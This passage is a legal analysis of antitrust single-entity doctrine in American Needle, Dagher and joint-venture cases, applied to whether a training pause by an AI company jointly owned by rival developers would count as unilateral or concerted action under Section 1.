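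Some of the league's decisions would pass. Teams do not compete in writing the rules of the game or hiring referees, so they could do these things as one firm, provided that their decisions did not affect competition elsewhere. A rule against hiring away one another's coaches would fail, because teams do compete for coaches. The government also borrowed an example from a leading antitrust treatise. If the NFL decides to play 12 games a season, it limits only its own output, but if it forbids its owners to arrange any other games, it restricts what they do outside the venture, and the decision becomes an agreement among them.

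A court can always review the creation of a joint company as concerted action, because the owners have merged nothing until they form it. The government applied the same reasoning to the teams' original decision to license through NFL Properties and to their later decisions to make it their exclusive agent, all of which changed how the teams competed.

The government was less sure about the later decisions to offer only licenses that covered every team and to use only one hat maker. If the teams had already fully merged their licensing, those might be the decisions of a single firm. American Needle had told the lower courts that it was challenging only the exclusive license to Reebok, though it later disputed that description of its case. The government therefore asked the justices to set the judgment aside and let the lower courts gather more facts and apply the test.

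The Supreme Court addressed the government's proposed test in footnote 9 of its opinion. It saw no need to rule on the test because the NFL would have lost under it anyway. The teams still owned their trademarks and were free to market them as they saw fit. They also controlled NFL Properties, so its decisions to offer only a blanket license and to choose a single hat maker were, for all practical purposes, the teams' decisions. The Court considered this already clear, although the government had thought it needed more evidence.

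The Court neither adopted nor rejected the test, but it did explain how it would decide one set of facts. Werden thinks that lower courts can use the test for joint ventures outside sport if they keep that result in mind. He also uses it to reconcile *American Needle* with *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), in which the Court had likened the pricing of a jointly owned gasoline company to that of a single firm. Shell and Texaco had stopped competing in the business they put into that company, whereas the football teams had not merged their licensing to the same degree.

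In Werden's view, *American Needle* leaves room for some joint companies to count as one firm. He gives the example of Penn-Olin, a chemical company that two manufacturers formed in 1960 and apparently ran to maximize its own profit. Neither parent competed in the market that Penn-Olin served, so neither had a reason to hold it back. He is much more doubtful about competitors that combine the operations supplying their own businesses. Such owners will probably care most about the products they sell to the public, and they could have the joint company produce less so that all of them sell less and charge more.

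A full training pool would be a supply venture of this kind, and the quality of its owners' competing chatbots would depend on which models it trained and when.

### The rule of reason and the settlement

The Court held only that the Reebok license was concerted action, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the license was legal under the rule of reason. Stevens wrote that football teams that need to cooperate "are not trapped by antitrust law". They have good reasons to make many decisions together, such as scheduling games, and may also agree to restraints that keep the teams evenly matched. A court may be able to approve some agreements quickly. Companies that lose the single-entity argument can therefore still win the case.

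They do have to defend what they did, and this can take years. Judge Moran had dismissed American Needle's claim of per se illegality early in the case. Back in the trial court, American Needle asked for a "quick look", the shortened form of the rule of reason that courts use when the harm to competition is obvious. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois refused in *American Needle, Inc. v. New Orleans Louisiana Saints* (2014). She held that a full inquiry was needed because the NFL and Reebok had offered plausible evidence that an exclusive license led to better design, quality and distribution.

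Coleman also refused to rule for the NFL and Reebok. They argued that American Needle had not defined a proper market in which to measure the harm. Werden had expected this point to cause American Needle trouble. Fans of one team do not readily buy another team's hat, so it is hard to say that the teams' logos compete. Coleman thought that American Needle did not need to define the market if it could show the harm directly. It had produced evidence that wholesale hat prices rose significantly soon after the Reebok deal while output fell, and that neither returned to its earlier level for years. The NFL disputed the analysis behind these figures, and Coleman left that dispute to a jury.

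The case never reached a jury. Coleman had set the trial for October 2015, but the court struck the date when it reassigned the case to another judge, according to the parties' *Status Report for Reassigned Case* (2015). The two sides had resumed settlement talks by early February 2015, and Mondaq reported that they reached an agreement in principle on February 16. They did not disclose the terms. After more than ten years of litigation, no court had decided whether the exclusive license was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

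## Jointly owned companies in the courts: subsidiaries, soccer, hospitals and Equilon

Many jointly owned companies fall between the wholly owned subsidiary in *Copperweld* and the football league in *American Needle*, and the Supreme Court has not given lower courts a formula for deciding which of them are single entities. Courts have considered subsidiaries with outside shareholders, a soccer league whose investors also ran its teams, and hospitals that pooled their income but kept their buildings. The Supreme Court has described one joint company, the gasoline seller Equilon, as a single entity, but did not decide whether Section 1 applied to it.

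### How much of a subsidiary the parent must own

*Copperweld* did not decide when a parent could conspire with a company it only partly owned. In a 2001 law review article, *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, Meyers found that lower courts had answered the question inconsistently.

The strictest courts treat parent and subsidiary as one firm only if the parent owns nearly all the shares. In *Aspen Title & Escrow v. Jeld-Wen* (1987), a federal court in Oregon held that a parent could not conspire with a subsidiary it owned 97.5 percent of, but could conspire with others in which it held 75 and 60 percent. The same court later decided that General Electric's 91.9 percent stake in a subsidiary was close enough to full ownership. When Meyers wrote, few courts had considered stakes between 75 and 90 percent, so companies in that range had little precedent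 to predict how a judge would treat them.

Other courts ask whether the parent has legal control, which usually means more than half of the voting shares. In *Novatel Communications v. Cellular Telephone Supply* (1986), a federal court in Georgia accepted a 51 percent stake as enough. It reasoned that the parent could step in whenever the subsidiary stopped serving its interests, as *Copperweld* had said of a parent that owns all of its subsidiary. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Majority-Owned Venture*, the Justice Department took a similar view in its 1988 guidelines for international business, though it later withdrew them for other reasons.

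Some courts set no ownership threshold and examine each relationship case by case. In *Livingston Downs Racing Association v. Jefferson Downs* (2002), a federal court in Louisiana asked who controlled the conduct and whether the companies' interests were united. It thought 72.5 percent ownership was enough if the parent actually had control. Meyers complained that some of these courts found the facts and announced a result, which gave companies little idea of what would satisfy the next judge.

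The strict approach and the control approach each reflect part of *Copperweld*'s reasoning. Suppose a parent can move $100 of profit from a subsidiary to itself, perhaps by having the subsidiary turn away a customer. If it owns 97.5 percent of the subsidiary, it gains only $2.50, because nearly all of the money was already its own. If it owns 51 percent, it gains $49 at the other shareholders' expense. So, as the strict courts assume, the two companies' interests are far from identical at 51 percent. But as the control courts assume, the subsidiary was never free to compete with the parent if the other shareholders cannot stop the parent.

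The control approach seems closer to the purpose of Section 1, since an agreement with a company that has to obey anyway removes no competition. Meyers favored a version that required the parent to have more than half of the common stock as well as voting control. That would prevent a company with most of the votes but little money at stake from claiming to be one firm with its subsidiary.

*American Needle* made this area less certain. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal article, written soon after the decision, argued that a majority-owned venture could pass *Copperweld*'s test but fail *American Needle*'s, because the majority owner controls the venture but the venture still brings together at least two independently owned businesses. The worry is justified mainly when the minority owner is a competitor with a say in the decision. An investor who holds 49 percent of the shares and has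 no competing business does not bring a rival's interests into the company.

These approaches also assume that one parent is in control. If developer A owned 51 percent of a training company and B, C and D shared the rest, a court might treat A and the company as one firm, but B, C and D would be outside that firm. If each of the four owned 25 percent, none would have control, and the ownership percentages in these cases would not help them.

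### Soccer investors who also ran the teams

Major League Soccer put much more of its business under one company than the NFL did. The previous top-level American league had folded in 1985, and the new league blamed this partly on the unequal wealth of the old league's independently owned teams and a lack of central control. In 1995 investors formed a company that owned every team, as well as the trademarks, tickets and broadcast rights. The company recruited and paid the players and largely decided which team each would play for.

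Some investors only put in money. Others, called operator/investors, had contracts with the league to run nine of its 12 teams, while the league ran the other three. An operator hired and paid the coach and general manager, paid half of the stadium rent, and sold local tickets and broadcast rights. It received half of the local ticket and concession revenue, part of the local broadcast revenue, and everything the team earned on overseas tours. All the investors then divided the league's remaining revenue equally. If a team sold $2 million of local tickets, its operator collected $1 million as manager, plus its equal share as an investor. An operator therefore gained much more from ticket sales at its own stadium than from sales at another operator's.

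In 1997 eight players sued Major League Soccer, alleging that its operators had agreed not to compete for their services. The trial judge held that the league and its operators were a single entity. In *Fraser v. Major League Soccer, L.L.C.* (2002), Chief Judge Michael Boudin of the First Circuit doubted that ruling but did not decide the question.

Boudin thought that the league resembled an ordinary company in many ways. It owned the teams and the players' contracts, and if ordinary investors had set up a company to own and manage every team, *Copperweld* would probably have protected it. He noted that no law requires two nearby stores in the same grocery chain to compete.

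But the operators were more than shareholders. Each hired its own staff, invested its own money in a team, and held rights in that team. It could sell those rights freely to another investor, or to an outsider if two-thirds of the board agreed. The operators also held a majority of the board's seats, and the board limited what each team could spend on players. That limit might have been the company's own policy or a way for the operators to avoid bidding against one another. Boudin called the league a hybrid between a single company and a cooperative arrangement among competitors.

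Boudin's reasoning anticipated *American Needle* by eight years. In both cases the owners controlled the joint company while running businesses of their own that could gain or lose from its decisions. The soccer league owned its teams, so the operators had given up much more than the football teams had, but Boudin still was not persuaded that they were one firm.

Boudin saw two ways the law could develop. Courts could extend *Copperweld* with tests for deciding which hybrids to protect, or make the rule of reason more flexible for businesses that depend on one another. He was wary of extending *Copperweld* because he could not see where the protection would stop. After 1984, several trial courts had treated franchise chains and their independent franchisees as single entities, using criteria he found too general to amount to a developed body of law. He also observed that the best arguments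 for the league's restrictions had little to do with its corporate structure. The league was a new and risky business, faced competition for players, and had not combined existing competitors.

Boudin could leave the single-entity question open because the players would have lost anyway. At the trial of their Section 2 claim, the jury had rejected their definition of the market as top-level professional soccer in the United States. The league had offered testimony that its players had also played in 67 foreign leagues. The players relied on the same market for their Section 1 claim, so any mistake about the single-entity question was harmless. Boudin also refused to apply the per se rule, because the investors had actually integrated their operations, had not competed before, and had raised soccer salaries in the United States.

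The Section 7 claim failed for a separate reason. The players argued that the investors would have owned competing teams if they had not combined in one company. The trial judge reasoned that forming the league could not have reduced competition, because the country had no active top-level league at the time. The First Circuit agreed that the new league had added a competitor without removing one.

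The players were really arguing that blocking the company would have produced even more competition, because the investors would have started a traditional league instead. Boudin noted that the Supreme Court had left open whether Section 7 could reach such a case. He did not need to decide, because nobody could say what the investors would have done, and they might have dropped the idea altogether. Developers who already train rival frontier models could not use the same defense, since pooling all their training would end existing competition.

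### Four hospitals with one income

After *American Needle*, courts have found it easier to classify joint bodies whose members compete in most of their business. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) discusses *Robertson v. Sea Pines*, which involved a property listing service run jointly by competing real estate brokers. Its rules barred members from charging separate fees for individual services and required each to keep an office in the area. The brokers argued that the listing service alone had made the rules, but a federal appeals court held that the competing brokers were acting together through the service.

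A group of hospitals in Dayton, Ohio, was harder to classify because its members had pooled their profits. Two hospitals signed a joint operating agreement in 1995, and the group eventually had four. They could not merge because a Catholic organization that owned one of them was not allowed to join a non-Catholic entity. Instead they created Premier Health Partners, which managed much of their business and negotiated with insurers but owned no assets and treated no patients. The hospitals divided the group's income and losses by a formula. Each kept its own property, board and chief executive, and filed its own tax return.

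In 2006 a group of doctors opened a 26-bed rival, the Medical Center at Elizabeth Place. It later sued, alleging that the Premier hospitals had pressed insurers to exclude it and had threatened doctors who worked with it. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought Premier and its hospitals were a single entity. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed this ruling by two votes to one in *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System* (2016).

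Judge Gilbert Merritt, writing for the majority, relied on the hospitals' conduct as well as their structure. The hospitals still marketed their own services, decided on staffing and patient care, and competed for doctors and patients. In 2010 a consultant working for Premier had interviewed 44 executives and other leaders from the group. One called Premier a "confederation of autonomous organizations", and another said that the structure was meant to keep everyone separate. The consultant concluded that the hospitals often competed with one another. The trial judge had refused to consider most of this evidence as anonymous hearsay, but the majority admitted it because the speakers worked for the defendants and were discussing their jobs.

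Merritt also relied on evidence that the group meant to keep the new hospital out. A Premier executive had told the new hospital's chairman, a doctor, that he was "the enemy" and that the hospital would not open. Letters and emails showed that doctors who worked with it had lost their office leases. Each Premier hospital had also signed contracts that limited insurers' freedom to add a new hospital to their networks. The majority decided only that a jury could reasonably conclude that the Premier hospitals were separate firms, so the judge should not have ended the case without a trial.

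Judge Richard Griffin dissented. He thought the hospitals' hostility to a newcomer was irrelevant to whether they were one firm, since a single company can be just as hostile to a rival. In his view, the test was whether the hospitals still had reasons to compete with one another, and he relied on the operating agreement to decide that.

The agreement gave each hospital's owner a fixed percentage of the group's combined net income. One owner, MedAmerica, received 55.35 percent, whether the income came from its own hospital or another in the group, so no hospital could make more money by taking patients from the others. Premier also approved the hospitals' budgets, controlled their major borrowing, and could remove their chief executives. The hospitals needed its permission to sell important assets outside the group. Griffin concluded that the hospitals owned their assets "in name only".

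Griffin was right that the majority confused two questions. Merritt took factors from a 1918 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, including the history and purpose of a restraint, which courts use to decide whether an agreement is reasonable. Whether separate firms made the agreement is a different question, and the executive's threats are of little help in deciding it.

The interviews are better evidence for the majority. The hospitals' executives thought they were competing for market share, which is odd if the hospitals' income did not depend on where patients went. The executives may have cared about the size and reputation of their own hospitals, or expected the agreement to end. A hospital that kept its buildings, board and brand could become a competitor again fairly quickly. Griffin replied that the interviews had covered many subjects and could not outweigh the terms of the agreement.

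At least one court has since used the same kind of inquiry for firms with no common ownership. Lindsay describes a Washington State case in which the attorney general sued Franciscan Health System over its agreements with The Doctors Clinic, an independent group of doctors. Franciscan had bought the clinic's surgical center and laboratory service and leased almost all of its other assets. The state asked the judge to rule before trial that the two were separate because neither owned the other. The judge refused because witnesses disagreed about how much control Franciscan had over the clinic.

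### Equilon's prices and what the Supreme Court left open

Shell and Texaco went further than the Dayton hospitals, which had combined their income but kept their hospitals. In 1998 the two longtime competitors combined their refining and marketing of gasoline in the western United States in a joint company, Equilon, and formed a parallel company, Motiva, in the east. Representatives of both owners sat on Equilon's board, and the owners shared its risks and profits. They expected Equilon and Motiva to save as much as $800 million a year nationwide. The FTC and four states approved Equilon on conditions that did not restrict its prices.

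Equilon sold gasoline to service stations under the Shell and Texaco brands and charged the same price for both. A class of station owners sued, arguing that Shell and Texaco had fixed prices and that the per se rule applied. They won in a federal appeals court, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006).

The Court held that the per se rule does not cover the prices that a lawful joint venture charges for its own products if the venture has genuinely combined its owners' operations. Justice Clarence Thomas explained that Shell and Texaco no longer competed in selling gasoline to western service stations. They took part in that market only through Equilon and shared its profits as investors, so there was no pricing agreement between competitors. The station owners apparently conceded that the per se rule would not have applied if Equilon had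 sold its gasoline under one brand. Thomas saw no reason to treat Equilon differently because it kept two brands.

The holding has limits. The Court presumed that Equilon was lawful, because regulators had approved it and the station owners had not challenged its creation. The station owners also had not brought a claim under the rule of reason. The Court said in a footnote that it did not need to address Shell and Texaco's alternative argument that Section 1 did not apply to joint ventures at all.

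Thomas wrote that Equilon's pricing was "little more than price setting by a single entity". He more likely meant to explain why the per se rule against price-fixing did not fit than to put the pricing outside Section 1 under *Copperweld*. He also wrote that anyone who thought the pricing anticompetitive should have challenged it under the rule of reason. That suggestion would make little sense if Equilon and its owners were one firm for every purpose, because Section 1 does not require a single firm's prices to be reasonable.

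Four years later, *American Needle* rejected the NFL's claim to be a single entity. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal article, some commentators reconciled the two opinions by noting that both left the joint company's conduct to the rule of reason, while others thought the Court had treated similar ventures in opposite ways.

Werden's explanation is that Shell and Texaco had effectively merged the business in question, while the football teams had not. This fits the facts, since Equilon owned the refineries, the storage and the distribution business, and Shell and Texaco had no competing sales to western service stations to protect.

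*Dagher* might have been a harder case if Equilon had sold its gasoline to Shell and Texaco and they had competed to resell it to the stations. Equilon would then have been the kind of supply venture that Werden distrusts, and Thomas's description of its owners as investors would have been incomplete.

### The hospitals' second appeal

*Dagher* also helped the Dayton hospitals when their case returned to the trial court. They argued that even if they were separate firms, the per se rule did not apply. Judge Timothy Black rejected this argument in 2016, then withdrew because he was based in Cincinnati and could not preside over a trial in Dayton. His replacement, Judge Walter Rice, reconsidered the ruling and dismissed the case less than a week before trial.

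The plaintiff appealed, and the Sixth Circuit ruled against it in *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place, LLC v. Atrium Health System* (2019). The plaintiff had brought only a per se claim, so it would lose if the hospitals' conduct had even a plausible benefit to competition.

Batchelder used *Dagher* to divide a joint venture's restraints into core, ancillary and naked ones. Only naked restraints fall under the per se rule. Suppose two bakers own a shop together. The price of the shop's bread is core, because the shop cannot operate without setting one. A promise by each baker not to open a competing shop next door is ancillary if it may help the joint shop succeed. An agreement on the price of cakes that each baker sells on her own is naked, because it has nothing to do with the shop.

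The main dispute was over contract clauses that let Premier's hospitals renegotiate their prices if an insurer added Elizabeth Place to its network. Premier called these clauses core because they concerned price. Batchelder disagreed, since Premier had removed them and was still operating. But she held that the clauses were ancillary, because an insurer may get lower rates from a hospital in return for sending it more patients. She also thought the hospitals had a plausible reason to end the leases of doctors who had invested in Elizabeth Place, since those doctors might otherwise benefit from a Premier hospital's offices and reputation while sending patients to its rival.

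This test is easy for defendants to pass. The Sixth Circuit followed four other appeals courts in asking only whether a restraint "may contribute" to the venture's success. The Eleventh Circuit had required the restraint to be necessary. Batchelder stressed that she was not deciding whether the clauses did more harm than good. The Premier hospitals had more than 55 percent of Dayton's inpatient surgery, so a rule-of-reason claim might have been worth bringing.

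The plaintiff might have succeeded with another theory, that insurers had agreed among themselves, at Premier's instigation, to keep Elizabeth Place out. The hospitals conceded that the per se rule would apply if the plaintiff could prove this. It would not have mattered whether Premier was one firm, because the insurers were separate companies. But the plaintiff had not included the agreement in its complaint, and Rice refused to let it add the claim so late. Two of the three appeals judges upheld his decision. The third, Judge Helene White, would have sent the claim to trial.

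Judge Jeffrey Sutton joined Batchelder's opinion but wrote separately that Griffin had been right in 2016. Sutton considered the hospitals a single entity because they were centrally controlled and shared profits by a schedule that did not depend on any one hospital's performance. He did not press the point because the hospitals won anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2019.

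Griffin and Sutton therefore thought that the hospitals were one firm, while Merritt and Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey, who joined his opinion, thought that a jury should decide. The four appeals judges divided evenly even though the operating agreement had been in force for more than 20 years. Lindsay points out that no jury ever decided the question.

### The facts that moved the courts

The courts gave more weight to control and to where the owners made their money than to formal ownership. The soccer league owned every team, but Boudin doubted that the league and its operators were one firm, because the operators controlled its board and earned money from their own teams. The Dayton hospitals kept separate title to their buildings, but two judges would have treated them as one firm because they had pooled their profits and accepted one manager. Equilon's owners had the strongest claim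 to be one firm because they no longer competed in its market and earned money there only through Equilon.

| Fact | Pointed towards one firm | Pointed towards separate firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A parent owned all or nearly all of the shares; for some courts, 51 percent was enough | Competing teams jointly owned the NFL's licensing company; one court found 75 percent of a subsidiary too little |
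| Control | Premier approved the hospitals' budgets and could remove their chief executives | The soccer operators held most of the seats on the league's board |
| Profit flows | Shell and Texaco shared Equilon's profits as investors; each Dayton hospital owner's share was fixed, wherever patients went | Soccer operators received half of their own teams' local ticket revenue; football teams had their own brands to profit from |
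| Retained assets | Equilon owned the refining, storage and distribution business | The Dayton hospitals kept their property, and the football teams kept their trademarks |
| Exit rights | The Dayton hospitals needed Premier's consent to sell important assets outside the group | Soccer operators could sell their rights in a team; football teams could return to separate licensing |
| Competition outside the venture | Shell and Texaco had stopped competing to sell gasoline to western stations | Football teams competed for fans, players and coaches; Dayton executives said that their hospitals competed for market share |

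## Would a pause by a jointly controlled AI developer be unilateral?

No court has ruled on an AI training company that competing developers own jointly, so any answer must be inferred from *Copperweld*, *American Needle* and later cases on jointly owned companies. The answer is clear for a contract pause and a full merger, and fairly clear for a partial pool. The full training pool is the hard case, because a pause there would involve several decisions, only some of which the joint company could make on its own.

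### The contract pause, the full merger and the partial pool

A single developer can pause whenever it likes. In late November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. If Anthropic made those decisions alone, Section 1 does not apply to them.

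If Anthropic had delayed because its rivals promised to do the same, the six weeks would be part of a contract pause. That is almost certainly concerted action, because the developers keep separate owners, products and profits. The dispute would mainly be over proof of the agreement, as it is in the September class action. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs there also rely on Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may now cite Anthropic's delay as a step in a common plan. Anthropic can answer that it had its own safety reasons and would have waited whatever the others did.

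A pause after a full merger would almost certainly be unilateral. The combined firm would have one owner and one stream of profit, so an order to stop training would be like an instruction from Copperweld to its subsidiary Regal. The remaining doubt is whether the developers merged to suppress competition, since companies cannot rely on an affiliation created for that purpose.

In a partial pool, A, B, C and D would still train frontier models in competition with the joint company and with one another. They would not have "effectively merged" their training, so they would fail the government's test in *American Needle*. If the parents' representatives voted to stop the joint company's training run, the vote would very probably be concerted action. It might do little harm, since the parents would go on training, and a court could well find it reasonable. But pausing the parents' own training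 would require a further agreement among them, which would be a contract pause even though they also owned a joint company.

Some partial pools would hardly raise this question. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that labs share computing for safety work and jointly build models for safety testing. It lists an agreed pause as a separate kind of collaboration. If a joint company that only made test models stopped making them, subscribers would not lose a product.

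Lawyers generally advise developers that work together on safety to keep making their own decisions, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* does. The parents in a partial pool can follow this advice by each deciding alone whether to continue its own training. A full training pool requires the opposite, because its members must show that they gave up their separate decisions about training completely enough to count as one firm.

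### The separate decisions in a full training pool

Suppose A, B, C and D have moved all their frontier training into one company. The company could halt its own training run, or finish a model and withhold it from the parents. The parents could promise not to train elsewhere, and they could delay their own products. A court could reach a different conclusion about each of these actions.

The case for calling a pause unilateral is strongest when the joint company halts its own training run. The company would be stopping its own work, on its own computers, on a model that no parent owned. That resembles the government's example of a football league that decides to play fewer games, which limits only the league's own output, and a production decision by Equilon, the gasoline company in *Dagher*.

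Even this decision could be challenged. The government's test is whether a decision significantly affects competition outside the merged business, and A, B, C and D would still sell rival assistants. If the training run stopped, all four assistants would lose their next improvement at once. The effect would resemble the government's example of a joint supplier that raises its owners' costs by overcharging them all for an input. The parents could reply that every decision of a joint supplier affects its owners' products to some degree, so under a strict reading even its choice of working hours would be an agreement among competitors. No court has settled how large the effect must be.

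Withholding a finished model would be harder to defend as the company's own act, and much would depend on the supply contracts. If each parent had a right to every finished model, the company could not withhold one until the parents gave up that right. If each gave it up because the others did, the parents would have agreed among themselves.

The company would have a stronger case that its pause was unilateral if it owned the model outright and had no obligation to supply it to anyone. Anthropic was in that position in 2026 when it kept its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, called Project Glasswing, to find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, called the consortium concerted action and warned that shutting others out could amount to an illegal joint refusal to deal. Her argument is stronger against what the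 members agreed among themselves than against Anthropic's decision not to release a model it had built alone. In a training pool, the parents would be both the company's owners and the customers it turned away. A court would probably treat the withholding as their joint decision, particularly if their representatives had voted for it.

The joint company cannot decide whether its parents train AI elsewhere, because that concerns what they do with their own money and staff. If the parents promise not to, they remove potential competition, because each could otherwise build or rent new computers and start training again. It would make no difference if each parent signed only with the joint company. In *Sealy*, the mattress makers received their territories from a company they controlled, and the Court still treated the division of territories as their own. No court has considered such a promise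 among AI developers, but under *Sealy* it would almost certainly be concerted action.

The promise could still be lawful. Owners often agree not to compete with their joint venture, since otherwise one owner might use what the venture has learned to compete against the others. While the company was training, a court might accept the promise as ancillary to the venture. That defense would be weaker during a pause, because the promise would mainly keep the owners from training a better model. A court could then see it as the means of restricting output.

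Suppose the company had already delivered a model, and the parents agreed to wait a year before putting it into their assistants. This would almost certainly be concerted action, and it is the decision most exposed to the per se rule, because the parents would be limiting output in a market where they still compete and the company doesn't need the agreement to operate. A parent could still delay a product on its own, or because no new model had arrived.

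Whether the parents would need to promise not to train elsewhere depends on the length of the pause. If they had handed over their chips and training staff, none could rebuild quickly, and a pause of a few months might hold without that promise. Over several years, a parent would have time to start again, so the company's own decision to halt would not be enough. The parents would then need the promise, which is an agreement among competitors whatever form their company takes.

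### Chips, weights, staff and votes

The company's claim to have made its own decision would also depend on which assets its parents kept. In *American Needle*, the Supreme Court stressed that each team "actually owns its share of the jointly managed assets". The comparable assets in AI are chips, data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Chips would be awkward to transfer because some developers rent them. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's final prospectus, which shows that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It owes the money however much computing it uses. If Anthropic permanently transferred these contracts to a joint company, it would give up the capacity. If it kept the contracts and lent the capacity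 to the company, it could take the capacity back, much as a football team could take back its logo. Either way, its bills would continue through a pause.

Weights are harder to transfer irrevocably than refineries because they are computer files. Shell and Texaco could not keep copies of the refineries they put into Equilon, but a developer that hands over its weights can keep a copy. It may need that copy to run its assistant, and it could also use it as the starting point for further training. To make the transfer irrevocable, the joint company would probably have to hold the only copies and run the models on the parents' behalf.

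Licenses can leave an owner with similar freedom. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A parent with the right to develop the joint company's technology further by itself would remain a potential competitor of that company.

The parents cannot hand over data and staff permanently. A parent's customers would keep producing new conversations with its assistant, and the parent would own that data unless it agreed to pass it on. Researchers could resign from the joint company and return to a parent. A court would probably give more weight to formal rights to recall staff or computing. If A could recall its people and chips on six months' notice, it could leave by itself and compete again. A would be closer to an ordinary shareholder if it could get them back only when the owners dissolved the whole company.

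Voting rules matter for the same reason. The Supreme Court thought it significant that NFL Properties needed more than a bare majority of its owners to approve licensing decisions. If each parent could veto a pause, the company would pause only when all four had separately chosen to, and the decision would look like a contract among them. A simple majority vote is closer to how an ordinary company decides, because it would bind a parent that lost. But without a veto, developers would be reluctant to risk losing their only source of new models.

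A veto would matter just as much at the end of a pause. If the company could resume training only with the agreement of all four parents, a parent whose assistant was selling well could prolong the pause against the wishes of the other three.

### What a 25 percent owner would vote for

Suppose A, B, C and D each own 25 percent of the training company, which must choose between starting a new run now and waiting a year. Starting now would raise the company's profit by $2 billion, or $500 million for each parent. The parents would all put the new model into their assistants, which earn most of their money. A has the most popular assistant because of features it built around the present model. A expects a better model to help its rivals catch up, reducing the profit from its own products by $1.5 billion. D is furthest behind and expects to gain the most from the new model.

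| Parent | Share of the company's extra profit | Change in profit from its own products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$0.50 billion | −$1.50 billion | −$1.00 billion |
| B | +$0.50 billion | +$0.25 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| C | +$0.50 billion | +$0.25 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| D | +$0.50 billion | +$1.00 billion | +$1.50 billion |
| All four | +$2.00 billion | $0 | +$2.00 billion |

A would vote to wait because it would lose $1 billion overall by starting, whereas an investor who owned a quarter of the company and nothing else would vote to start. If A had a veto, the company would give up $2 billion to protect A's separate business.

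A may also sincerely believe that the next model is dangerous. A court could accept this and still find concerted action, because the test is whether the parties have separate economic interests, and A's interests are plainly separate. If the four parents pooled all their profits and took a quarter each, A would gain $500 million from starting the run and would have the same financial reason as the others to vote for it.

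A unanimous vote would not prove that the parents had one interest either. Suppose a new model would earn the company $2 billion but set off a price war among the assistants that cost each of the four parents $800 million in profit from its own products. After receiving its $500 million share of the company's gain, each parent would still lose $300 million, so all four would vote to wait. This is what Werden feared from competitors that own their supplier together. Pooling profits would not change the vote, because the four together would still be $1.2 billion worse off if they started the run. It would only help them argue that one firm had made the decision, which would then fall into the gap in Section 1 that Stevens criticized in *Copperweld*.

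Microsoft's position as a part-owner of OpenAI is similar to A's, except that Microsoft does not control OpenAI. It held 24 percent of OpenAI in September 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI that quarter, about 11 percent of its total. As an investor, Microsoft recorded a net gain of only $207 million on OpenAI in the quarter, compared with a total net profit of $36.6 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

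Microsoft receives far more revenue from OpenAI as a business partner than it records in accounting gains as a shareholder, although revenue is not profit and the accounting gain may understate what the stake is worth. If Microsoft had a vote on a pause, it would have to consider the cloud sales it might lose and the effect on its own AI products.

### The stakes that AI companies already hold in one another

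Several companies that compete in AI already own parts of one another, and the developers might cite these stakes as evidence that they are partly one business. The stakes below are economic interests, which do not necessarily come with voting rights.

| Owner | Developer | Stake | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24 percent | September 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6 percent | November 2026 |
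| Google | Anthropic | 13.4 percent | November 2026 |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to 25 percent in June 2026, according to Infobae, which cites TechCrunch's report on Microsoft's regulatory filing. The Anthropic figures come from its final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports them. Amazon also holds Anthropic notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12 percent. Microsoft also bought shares in Anthropic in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock market listing.

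These stakes fall well short of making the companies one firm. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. Anthropic's seven founders control it through a company of their own, which was expected to hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Even the courts most willing to treat a parent and a partly owned subsidiary as one firm have required control, which Google and Amazon lack.

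Google's financial interests also remain mostly separate from Anthropic's. Suppose a customer who brings in $100 a year in profit switches from Google's Gemini to Claude and is worth the same to Anthropic. Google loses $100 and regains $13.40 through its Anthropic shares, so it still has good reason to keep the customer. In *American Needle*, the Supreme Court quoted a scholar's remark that common interests may "partially" unite the owners of a joint venture, and emphasized that word.

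Anthropic's own description of these relationships would help a plaintiff. Its prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warns of conflicts of interest that Anthropic may not be able to anticipate or prevent. Google trains Gemini, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. The defendants would find it difficult to argue in court that Google and Anthropic had a single interest after Anthropic told investors that Google was its competitor.

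A training pool would complicate the links. If Google and Anthropic were two of four equal parents, Google would own 25 percent of the pool directly and another 3.35 percent through Anthropic. Amazon would not be a parent, but it would have an indirect interest of 3.65 percent while selling models that compete with those of the pool's owners. Google and Amazon would also earn money by renting out chips, and they keep part of the price when customers buy Claude through their clouds.

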